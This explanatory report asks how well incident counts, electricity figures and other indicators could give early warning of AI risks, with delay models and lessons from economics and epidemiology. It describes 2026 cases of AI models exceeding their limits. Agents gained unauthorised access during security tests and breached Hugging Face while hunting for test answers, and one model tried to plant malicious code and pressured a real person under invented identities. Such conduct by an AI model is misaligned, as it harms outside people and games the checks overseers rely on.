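No authority keeps a mandatory record of deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues tried to correct the press-based count. Their dataset covers 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count stayed near zero until the end of 2022 and surged in 2023, but their adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022, almost a year earlier. They argue that the underlying risk had changed before the raw count showed it.

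To adjust the series, they used a regression to predict the number of incidents in each month:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × media attention + log(exposure),

where t is time. Media attention is the number of Google searches for "deepfake", relative to its peak. For exposure they used the stars that users had given to eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with each star losing half its weight every two years. The adjusted series is the logarithm of the actual number minus the logarithm of the expected one, so it is positive when there are more incidents than the model predicts. PELT then looked for changepoints in it.

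Nobody could have seen this break at the time. The regression uses data up to September 2025, so the expected number for March 2022 depends partly on what happened in the three years afterwards. The database also recorded only about 0.7 deepfake incidents a month from October 2021 to December 2022, or roughly ten in total, so an analyst in the spring of 2022 would have had to detect a lasting change from a handful of news stories.

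The date also depends on the settings. When Abraham and colleagues tested different half-lives for the stars, the main break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. With a lower penalty for extra changepoints, the clearest rise came in January 2023, when the raw count also surged. Every version has a quiet early period and a higher later one, as they emphasise, but so does the raw count, and the adjustment was supposed to add an earlier date.

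GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure because a star is a bookmark and doesn't show how often, if ever, someone used the program. The eight programs also don't include commercial services. When xAI's chatbot Grok began to make sexualised images of real people on request, it produced 6,700 an hour by one estimate that Booth cites, but this use would not have added any stars to the count.

Dividing incident counts by the popularity of the tools can also hide the danger. Between February and September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. But the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average because the number of stars had grown so much. If deepfakes do harm because the tools are easy to obtain, correcting for how many people have them removes much of what the indicator should measure.

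The explanation for the March 2022 date is also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues say the date coincides with the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but in their appendix they describe Roop as the tool that set off a "viral explosion" in 2023. That would fit the surge in the raw count but cannot explain a break the year before.

### Records that companies hold

Companies' own records can reveal incidents that public databases miss. California had received 793 collision reports from self-driving car companies, while the AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving incidents worldwide over more than ten years. Companies that provide chatbots and agents have similar information in their logs, including how many tasks people run, the exposure figure that public databases lack, but they disclose little of it. The new laws in Europe and California require them to report only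 the most serious incidents. The Observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and publish serious cases of lost control.

For some harms, no company has a complete record. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents added to the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown developer. When a scammer uses a deepfake on Facebook, the press can name Meta but usually not the developer of the deepfake tool. If the tool runs on the scammer's own computer, its developer has no log of the event.

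Companies also miss incidents in their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Paeth and colleagues add that some facts about incidents are lost for good because a system never logged them or someone deleted the logs.

An incident count based on company records depends on how likely the company is to record each incident. Suppose an AI company's agents take 100,000 harmful actions a year and its monitors catch 10% of them. If the company improves its monitors to catch 20%, its incident count rises from 10,000 to 20,000. A rival with the same number of harmful actions but no monitors would report none.

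## How late does the alarm come?

Even a company with complete logs can take months to notice what is in them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its account on 9 October, 83 days after the tip was sent. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

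An event like this can raise an alarm on a dashboard only after someone notices it, an editor records it, and an organisation publishes a total that includes it and crosses the threshold. The organisation may revise that total later. The *reporting delay* is the time from an event to its entry in a record. The *publication lag* is the time from the end of a measured period to the release of its figure. The *detection delay* is the whole time from a real change in risk to the alarm.

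### From an event to a published figure

In the Philadelphia case, noticing took 72 of the 83 days. It also took up most of the delay in four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began to look for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three of the four. Staff came across the fourth, which the search had missed, while gathering records for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

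| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth intrusion | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Earliest of the first three intrusions | April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 9 October |

Outsiders gave no earlier warning. The police department's website had treated the tip as spam, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached about the intrusions had not detected them. A database of press reports therefore had nothing to record until Anthropic disclosed the incidents. A dashboard that dated these five incidents by publication would show none in the first half of 2026 and then a cluster from late July to October, although the events began in January.

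Periodic reporting can add further delay. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it publishes risk reports every three to six months. If an incident just misses one report, it could be six months before the next one comes out.

Once the press knows about an incident, coverage can be fast. Abraham and colleagues measured the delay between incidents in the AI Incident Database and the reports about them. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days. For self-driving incidents, the mean was 170 days, but a few very late reports account for much of that. The curve they fitted to these delays has a median of about 17 days. On that curve, about 42% of incidents are reported within ten days, California's limit for collision reports, and about 18% take more than six months.

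The one-day median for deepfakes probably leaves out most of the editors' work, because many of the entries they added in summer 2026 describe much older incidents.

Official totals can take much longer. Berkeley Lab's latest estimate of data-centre electricity use came out in June 2026, but its last historical year is 2024. Smith and colleagues explain that their main shipment data covered only the first three quarters of 2025, so any figure for that year would be partly a projection. The 2024 figure was published about 17.5 months after the year ended, and almost two years after any change in the middle of 2024.

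Later revisions can undo an alarm. Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2023 fell from 176 TWh in the December 2024 edition to about 168 TWh in the June 2026 update. A dashboard with a threshold of 170 TWh would have raised an alarm and cancelled it 18 months later.

A real change may also never cross the threshold. Abraham and colleagues identify a period of raised deepfake risk from March 2022 to September 2025, when their adjusted series averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. No month in that period reached their outbreak threshold of two standard deviations.

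### How dilution delays an alarm

A simple model shows how dilution and publication lag combine. Suppose a total starts at 1 and the dangerous part of it has a share s. That part doubles every D months, while the rest of the total behaves exactly as forecasters expect. After t months, the total exceeds the forecast by

s × (2^(t/D) − 1).

Ordinary random variation in the total has a standard deviation of σ, measured as a fraction of the total. The dashboard raises an alarm when the excess reaches k standard deviations, or kσ. Setting the excess equal to kσ and solving for t gives D·log₂(1 + kσ/s). If the figure appears after a publication lag of L months, the detection delay is

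T = D·log₂(1 + kσ/s) + L.

Suppose the dangerous part starts at 1% of the total and doubles every six months, the noise is 5%, the threshold is two standard deviations, and the publication lag is six months. Then kσ/s = 2 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 10, and the alarm comes after T = 6 × log₂(11) + 6 = 26.8 months. By then, the dangerous part has grown by a factor of (1 + kσ/s) × 2^(L/D) = 11 × 2 = 22.

If someone could measure the dangerous part directly, with the same percentage of noise, s would be 1 and the alarm would come after 6.8 months, when the part had grown 2.2-fold.

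| Dangerous part's starting share | Total crosses the threshold | Alarm, after publication | Growth of the part by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (measured directly) | 0.8 months | 6.8 months | 2.2-fold |
| 10% | 6 months | 12 months | 4-fold |
| 1% | 20.8 months | 26.8 months | 22-fold |
| 0.1% | 39.9 months | 45.9 months | 202-fold |

The smaller shares are realistic. One of the largest training runs of 2025 used well under 1% of US data-centre electricity.

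With faster growth, the alarm comes sooner, but the danger is greater by then. The forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete has doubled about every 4.3 months. With that doubling time and a starting share of 1%, the alarm would come after 21 months instead of 27, but the dangerous part would have grown 29-fold instead of 22-fold. The post also shows that four different growth curves fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts, so a constant doubling time is more a convenient assumption than an established fact.

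A longer publication lag does more harm because the danger keeps doubling until the figure is published. With Berkeley Lab's lag of 17.5 months and the original doubling time of six months, the alarm would come after 38 months, when the danger would have grown 83-fold.

The most doubtful assumption is that the rest of the total follows its forecast. If efficiency gains left the rest lower than expected by 5% of the total, the dangerous part would have to make up the difference, and the alarm would come after 30 months. If the rest were higher than expected by 10% of the total, a false alarm would sound at once. Berkeley Lab's range for 2030 allows for larger errors in both directions.

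The model also assumes that the danger keeps growing. If the dangerous part tripled from 1% to 3% of the original total and then stopped, the total would rise by 2%, less than half a standard deviation, and its average would never reach the threshold.

### Fewer false alarms or a shorter delay

Lowering the threshold shortens the delay, but random variation then triggers more false alarms. The table reuses the worked example, with a starting share of 1%, and assumes monthly readings with independent, normally distributed noise.

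| Threshold | Alarm, after publication | Growth of the part by then | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 21.5 months | 12-fold | 6 months |
| 2 standard deviations | 26.8 months | 22-fold | 44 months |
| 3 standard deviations | 30 months | 32-fold | 62 years |

Because the danger grows exponentially, raising the threshold from two standard deviations to three delays the alarm by only about three months and nearly eliminates false alarms. Lowering it from two to one brings the alarm about five months earlier, but the dashboard would then give a false alarm twice a year. These figures are based on when growth alone would push the total over the threshold. An unusually high month could trigger an earlier alarm, but nobody could tell it from a false one.

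Engineers who monitor factory production face the same trade-off. They describe it with the *average run length*, the expected number of readings before an alarm. This number should be large when nothing has changed and small after a real change. A chart that signals whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations above or below the mean gives a false alarm every 370 readings on average, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software company SigmaXL.

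That chart looks at each reading on its own, so ten slightly high months in a row count for nothing. A *cumulative-sum chart* adds them up:

C(t) = max[0, C(t−1) + z(t) − a].

Here z(t) is how many standard deviations the latest reading is above its expected value, and a is an allowance that the chart subtracts at each reading. The alarm comes when the sum C exceeds a limit h. A matching sum tracks readings below the expected value.

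A common choice is a = 0.5 and h = 5. If nothing has changed, each reading lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. If the true level rises by one standard deviation, each reading adds 0.5 on average, so the sum should reach 5 after about ten readings. The exact average is 10.4, according to SigmaXL. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports one false alarm in 465 readings. The three-standard-deviation chart would take about 44 readings to catch the same rise and gives slightly more false alarms.

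In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting the allowance to half the shift that the chart should detect. No other chart with the same false-alarm rate then detects that shift faster on average. Smaller shifts take longer to detect. With an allowance of 0.5, a rise of half a standard deviation takes about 38 readings to detect.

For a diluted total, a cumulative-sum chart gives only modestly earlier warning. In the worked example, ignoring noise, the cumulative sum reaches its limit after 20 months, while the total takes 24 months to reach the three-standard-deviation threshold. The publication lag is the same for both, so the better chart adds about four months of warning. Measuring the dangerous part directly adds about 20 months.

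The run lengths are also measured in readings, so a run length of ten means ten months for a monthly incident count but a decade for an annual electricity estimate. A dashboard with many series will also give more false alarms. If 20 independent monthly series each give a false alarm every 465 months on average, the dashboard gives one about every 23 months.

Starting the sum at half its limit instead of at zero can speed up detection. SigmaXL calculates that this cuts the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, but makes false alarms slightly more frequent, at one in 430 readings. The gain applies only if the rise has already happened when monitoring starts.

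### Why the latest months look too low

Reporting delays also distort the shape of a trend. Suppose 40% of incidents enter a database in the month they happen, 30% a month later, 20% two months later and 10% three months later. Suppose also that ten incidents happen each month from January to March and twenty in April.

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
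| Share recorded by the end of April | 100% | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Incidents recorded by the end of April | 10 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Corrected estimate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

At the end of April, the raw count seems to have fallen since January, even though incidents have just doubled. Epidemiologists have the same problem with new cases of a disease and call it *right-truncation*. The toolbox paper *Nowcast-It* gives typical delays of several days for influenza, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS.

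*Nowcasting* estimates the complete count before the late reports arrive. The simplest version divides the number recorded so far by the share usually recorded by then, so April's eight recorded incidents give an estimate of 8 / 0.40 = 20. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) learn these shares from a "reporting triangle" in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. Each row is a period in which cases occurred, and each column is a length of delay. The lower right corner is empty because those reports have not arrived yet. They fill it in one column at a time, assuming that delays follow the same pattern as before. To estimate the uncertainty, they apply the method to past dates and measure how far off it would have been.

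Johnson and colleagues tested the method on German COVID-19 hospitalisations and British norovirus cases, and it improved on the raw counts in both. *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays* argues that correcting the latest counts, instead of telling people to ignore them, could have affected decisions in New York City in the autumn of 2020. The mayor signalled on 29 September that he intended to close schools and non-essential businesses in certain neighbourhoods, and the state's governor intervened a week later. By then, cases had been rising throughout the city.

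AI incidents are harder to nowcast because there are so few. If a database normally has 40% of a month's incidents by the end of the month, each additional entry raises the estimate by 2.5. Abraham and colleagues allowed their correction to multiply the latest month's deepfake count by up to five. That limit seems too high. With a median delay of one day, at least about half of a month's incidents should be on record when the month ends, so a correction much above two would exaggerate the count.

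The correction for self-driving incidents may be too small. It covers only the most recent six months, a window meant to include 95% of delays, but about 18% of delays on the fitted curve are longer than six months.

Nowcasting also depends on reporting delays staying the same, and those for AI incidents have changed a great deal. Before 2019, deepfake incidents often took several years to come to light. Publicity can change the delays within weeks. Suppose a scandal makes journalists faster, so that 80% of incidents enter the database in the first month instead of 40%. Ten incidents would produce eight entries, and the usual correction, which divides by 40%, would give an estimate of 20 and raise a false alarm. Nowcasting cannot add incidents that nobody will ever report. The Philadelphia tip would have stayed in a spam folder if Anthropic had not found it.

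### Direct measures are late too

In the worked example, direct measurement reduced the delay to about seven months, of which six were publication lag. For AI capabilities, direct measurement means testing the models, and a test can miss an ability that a model already has. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, assuming that danger rises by one unit per time step and comparing two rates at which tests detect it. When danger crosses a threshold, evaluators notice on average 0.5 steps late at the higher rate and 1.5 steps late at the lower rate. At the lower rate, they also miss the crossing altogether in almost one case in ten.

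Testing budgets can also create a lag. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated tests of AI models every three months from 2025 to 2030. The simulation used METR's data on how long a task takes a person and how likely an AI model is to complete it. In those data, the length of task that models could handle doubled about every seven months, more slowly than the later estimate of 4.3 months. The cost of a test task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would need for it.

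In the simulation, a full set of tests ranged from tasks a model completed 90% of the time to tasks it completed 10% of the time. When the budget was too small, evaluators dropped the hardest tasks first because they cost the most. A model reached the danger threshold when it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about two weeks.

One of the two scoring methods Bova compared is a weighted score, meant to represent common practice, that gives more credit for success on harder tasks. If evaluators drop those tasks, a model cannot earn the credit for them, so its score can stay below the threshold after its ability has passed it. With smaller budgets, detection came substantially later, and the chance of no detection by 2030 increased.

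The other score, METR's, is the task length at which a logistic curve fitted to the success rates falls to 50%. Suppose a model completes 95% of one-day tasks and 80% of four-day tasks. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 14 days, so evaluators could infer that the model was near the threshold without giving it any two-week tasks. In Bova's simulations, this score had no such lag, even with large budget cuts.

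The simulated conditions favoured the logistic score, however. Bova generated the results from logistic curves with a fixed slope, although the slopes in METR's data varied considerably. Real models might not follow the same curve on tasks much longer than any they have attempted. The simulations also left out the time evaluators need to learn how to get a model's best performance, which Bova suggests adding.

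Published academic tests are further behind. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected more than 18,000 papers that test language models. For the 12,668 they could score, they compared the models tested with the most capable one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, roughly 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

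The size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the testing date for most papers, which do not report it. The median gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 scored papers that gave a date. Those papers may come from more careful researchers who choose better models. Some of the gap reflects model choice rather than delay, since researchers often test a smaller model when a more capable one from the same family is already available.

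## On which risks would a dashboard stay silent?

The delay formula holds only if a growing danger eventually changes a total. Some dangers never do, and others do so only after the harm has happened. An alarm can fail in six main ways, and events in 2026 illustrate most of them.

### Six ways for an alarm to fail

A dashboard may give no warning of a harm that comes as a single event with no smaller ones before it. Suppose such a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening each year. Ten years would pass without one 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35), so a long run of zeros is weak evidence of safety. A dashboard may also give no warning of a very fast event. An outbreak that starts on one computer and doubles every day reaches a million computers in 20 days, which can fall entirely between two monthly readings.

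The danger may also arise inside a few companies before they release anything. The Loss of Control Observatory can count an incident only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X (Eastern Eye, 2026). Most of the people who did so in 2026 were software developers using AI at work. Nobody outside a company can post about a model that only its staff can use. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about AI that speeds up AI research. They consider the size of that speed-up the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains, and think outsiders would measure it far less reliably than the companies could.

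Some harms take little computing power to cause. Generating a message that tricks a bank clerk takes about as much computing as generating one that helps with homework, so the two can't be told apart from totals of chips and electricity.

The total number of attacks can fall even while AI-assisted attacks rise. NCC Group (2026), a British security company, counted 3% fewer ransomware attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Suppose there had been 1,000 attacks in the earlier quarter, 100 of them AI-assisted. If AI-assisted attacks then doubled to 200 and the others fell from 900 to 770, the total would still be down by 3%.

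A threshold set under earlier conditions may now be too high, so that the alarm comes late or never, or too low, so that it stays on permanently. If a dashboard had set its threshold at twice the Observatory's count for October 2025, the alarm would have been on by March 2026, when the monthly count was 4.9 times as high as in October. The jump in July could not have set it off again.

Finally, the people being measured may change their behaviour to stay below the threshold.

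### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of the law, only one of which requires anyone to cheat.

- *Regressional*: a reading combines the true risk with noise, so choosing the highest readings also means choosing the largest errors. If risk and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any excess is noise on average. A country with 40 more recorded incidents than the average would have a true excess of about 20.
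- *Extremal*: a relationship that held over the usual range fails outside it. Chip sales and AI capability may rise together for years and then separate when developers find better training methods.
- *Causal*: someone moves the indicator without affecting the risk. If a government capped data-centre electricity, companies would buy more efficient chips. The total would level off, but developers could go on training more dangerous models.
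- *Adversarial*: someone deliberately distorts the reading, as smugglers do when they declare AI servers as computer parts.

Laws that use such measures create reasons to distort them. New York's RAISE Act defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, so a developer could avoid its duties by stopping just below the limit. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the act also gives some organisations a reason not to report incidents. If they acted on it, the law could reduce the number of reported incidents, although it was meant to make the count more complete. The paper recommends making reports easier to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

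### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were looking for the answers to the test. This was a case of Goodhart's law, since the test score was supposed to measure how well the models could find and exploit security flaws on their own.

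One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which played the larger part, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover the prototype.

Neither the electricity data nor the chip data gave any sign of what was coming. Berkeley Lab's electricity estimates stopped at 2024, and chip sales were growing at their usual rate. The Observatory's count, which was based on posts that were already public, came closest to a warning. Its rise up to March was real evidence that AI agents were ignoring instructions and deceiving people more often. But the posts described everyday use, so they could not show that a company's test environment was insecure.

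The specific warning signs were inside OpenAI. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) cites two from the company's technical report. In late May, an internal team saw agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

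OpenAI now accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. But investigators who know the outcome will find signals that seem to have pointed to it. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, which would give the alert's likelihood ratio. The employees' warning is less open to this objection, because they could point to a weakness in monitoring whether or not a breach followed.

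The public received a more general warning on 22 June. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reported that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) said advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk over the coming months. The warning was based on expert judgement, and no total had crossed a threshold.

Similar incidents had occurred earlier at Anthropic, including the January intrusion that the company discovered only in August. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. If the search was reliable, such intrusions were very rare as well as hidden. Even a complete public count of Anthropic's cases would have contained only four events, too few to show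 a trend.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

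The 19 actions took place in ten of the exercise's 122 runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and the tenth was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate of 3%. AISI warns that the conditions were unusual because it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Still, these are rates of harmful behaviour for a known amount of use, which none of the public series can provide.

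All 19 actions fell between 25 and 28 July, so a monthly count could not have given any warning. By its own account, AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved, which is a clear example of an outdated threshold. General security monitoring caught the activity, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation while it ran.

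Some of this was foreseeable. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, so there was public evidence that models under test could attack outsiders. That left enough time to pause a test, though very little to redesign one. It was harder to foresee that an agent would invent identities to pressure a real person, which AISI had never observed before.

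In an October follow-up from AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. An indicator based on models' answers to safety questions would therefore have been falsely reassuring. AISI (2026) adds that the findings matter outside testing because people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks.

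### Two discoveries without victims

In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that can adapt its strategy as it spreads from one machine to another. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the breach at Hugging Face.

A demonstration has no victims, so it would not appear in a database of harmful incidents. A real worm of this kind could also be hard to see in the other two series. If it ran on computers that people already owned, it would need no new AI chips, and its electricity use would show up on household and office bills instead of in data-centre figures. The models' developers would have no logs of it either.

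It is unclear whether the dashboard should have shown a warning in this case. The researchers showed that such a worm was possible, not that anyone was about to release one. But anyone could have learned of the possibility from the demonstration, without waiting for a total to change.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and told the US government. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

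Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. Such weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The ability to find them has changed, but an incident count will not reflect this until somebody uses that ability to do harm. Finding them may not take much computing either. The work on HAWK took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. If all of that money had bought electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would have paid for one gigawatt-hour, or about 0.0005% of what US data centres used in 2024.

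Training the model took far more computing than that, so data on chip and electricity use reflected the investment that made the discovery possible. The data could not show that one result would be an ability to break cryptography.

The July paper was a much better sign. It also described an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use, but together they gave readers good reason to expect more discoveries. Readers could not have known then that the next ones would concern cryptography people rely on.

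The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long the public went without a warning. The companies have good reason to do this, since publishing the details early could help attackers before defenders are ready. A public dashboard would therefore miss some dangers even if the people who knew about them were behaving responsibly.

### What each series showed

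| Event | Electricity and chips beforehand | Incident counts beforehand | Knowable at the time | Clear only in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach at Hugging Face, July | Usual growth; no electricity figure for 2026 | Rising reports of disobedient agents, none about this test | To OpenAI: agents going online in May, an alert in June, staff warnings. To the public: the Five Eyes statement | That the May and June signals would lead to a breach |
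| AISI's test, July | No sign | Same rise, nothing specific | OpenAI's disclosure four days earlier | That an agent would deceive and pressure real people |
| Worm demonstration, June | No sign | Nothing to count | The demonstration itself | Whether anyone will build such a worm for real |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, December | General growth in AI, no sign of this ability | Nothing to count | To the public: the July attacks. To the companies and the US government: the weaknesses themselves | That the next discoveries would affect cryptography in use |

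People remember these four surprises partly because no indicator had signalled them beforehand, so the table is not a fair sample for estimating how often totals miss a danger. In every case, the first evidence available was a test result, a security alert or somebody's judgement. None of the four depended on two changes cancelling out, but that kind of failure would be hard to recognise because nothing would seem to happen.

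### Where totals can warn in time

Unlike these four events, fraud consists of many separate losses, mostly to members of the public, and it grows as more criminals adopt the same tools. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 303 reports of incidents with a direct financial loss in the second quarter of 2026. If such reports arrive independently at a constant rate, the standard deviation of the quarterly count is about √303 ≈ 17. An alert threshold two standard deviations above normal would be about 35 extra reports, so a 12% rise in one quarter would cross it.

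The fraud total is also useful without identifying AI as the cause. A bank can delay a suspicious payment whether a person or a model wrote the message that prompted it. The police and the banks need to know how much fraud there is and whom it affects, and the NCSC's figures help with both. Among the age groups with data, people aged 45 to 54 reported the highest losses, about NZ$840,000 in total. The figures still depend on victims coming forward.

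A late alarm is still useful for a harm that continues, but an alarm that comes after a single catastrophe prevents none of the harm. Median forecasts from experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute imply that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will grow by about 22% a year if AI progress is rapid, and 14% if it is slow. If losses grew by 22% a year for ten years and nobody responded during the first three, 87% of the ten-year total would still lie ahead.

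Strain on power grids, which depends on the whole load, is even better suited to a total. Whether the warning comes early enough depends on three lengths of time:

T + R < H,

where T is the detection delay, R is the time needed to respond, and H is the time from the start of the change to serious harm.

Suppose a region's demand starts to grow by 5% a year and its grid can carry 30% more than it carries now. The spare capacity lasts ln(1.30) / ln(1.05) = 5.4 years. The alarm threshold is a 5% rise, which takes a year, and new lines take three years to build. If the grid operator publishes metered demand after three months, T + R is 4.25 years, which leaves more than a year to spare. With Berkeley Lab's publication lag of 17.5 months, T + R is almost 5.5 years, and the lines are finished about a month too late.

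Faster growth can make even good data insufficient. If demand grows by 10% a year, it crosses the threshold after six months, but the spare capacity lasts only 2.8 years, less than the time it takes to build the lines. The operator would have to act on forecasts or find a quicker response, such as asking data centres to reduce their use at peak times.

Someone must also be ready to act on the alarm. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare contingency plans and agree beforehand which observable changes will make them reconsider their assumptions. Without such a plan, R includes the time spent arguing about what the reading means. Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI systems gain transformative abilities in the late 2020s, and that monitoring must detect sudden breaks as well as trends.

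The inequality is hardest to meet when the response is slow and the first visible sign is the harm itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their move to the newer cryptographic standards by several years, and they still expect it to continue into the first half of 2027. If they had waited for a rise in recorded attacks, T would have been at least as long as H, and all of R would have come after the damage began.

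## What happened when other fields relied on such indicators?

Economists and epidemiologists have used similar indicators for dangers that recur, so they can count hits, misses and false alarms, whereas we can't tell from the surprises of 2026 how often totals miss a danger. In one industrial safety case, a company trusted a reassuring figure, and investigators later worked out what the figure had left out.

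### The signals method

In 1999 the economists Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart published a study of 26 banking crises and 76 currency crises in 20 countries since 1970. They checked whether ordinary monthly statistics, such as exports, share prices and bank deposits, had behaved unusually around the time of each crisis. Analysts can read these figures without judging why a bank is in trouble.

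Their signals method checks each month whether a series has crossed its threshold (Y) and whether a crisis falls within a set window around that month (E). The *noise-to-signal ratio* is

P(Y | not E) / P(Y | E),

which is the likelihood ratio of an alarm turned upside down. At 1, alarms are as common in quiet times as near a crisis. At 0.2, an alarm multiplies the odds of a crisis by five.

Kaminsky and Reinhart set thresholds as percentiles of each country's own history. If the threshold for exports is the tenth percentile, a country gets an alarm in the months when its export growth is in the lowest tenth of its record. Using each country's own history keeps those with volatile exports from getting alarms all the time. For each series, the researchers tried a range of percentiles and kept the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio across all countries.

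For currency crises, the window covered the 24 months beforehand. For banking crises, it ran from 12 months before the start to 12 months after, because these often peak long after they begin. An alarm for a banking crisis could therefore count as a success even if the crisis had already started.

In a companion study of currency crises, which the two economists published with Saul Lizondo in 1998, some indicators did much better than others. The best was the real exchange rate, a currency's value adjusted for inflation.

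| Indicator | Crises with at least one alarm | Months with an alarm, before crises | Months with an alarm, otherwise | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 57% | 25% | 5% | 0.19 |
| Exports | 85% | 17% | 7% | 0.42 |
| Imports | 54% | 9% | 11% | 1.16 |

About 28% of the months in the sample fell within two years before a crisis. When the real exchange rate gave an alarm, the probability of a crisis within two years was 67%, so about a third of its alarms were false. It gave no alarm before 43% of crises. Choosing the threshold with the lowest ratio tends to produce this result, because a strict threshold avoids false alarms but misses more crises.

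The share of crises with at least one alarm can be misleading without the false-alarm rate. An alarm that went off at random in 5% of months would sound at least once in 71% of two-year windows (1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71). Actual alarms cluster, so this comparison understates how well the real exchange rate performed.

Warning times can also be misleading. On average, the first alarm came between a year and a year and a half before the crisis, even for imports, whose alarms were slightly more common in quiet times than before crises.

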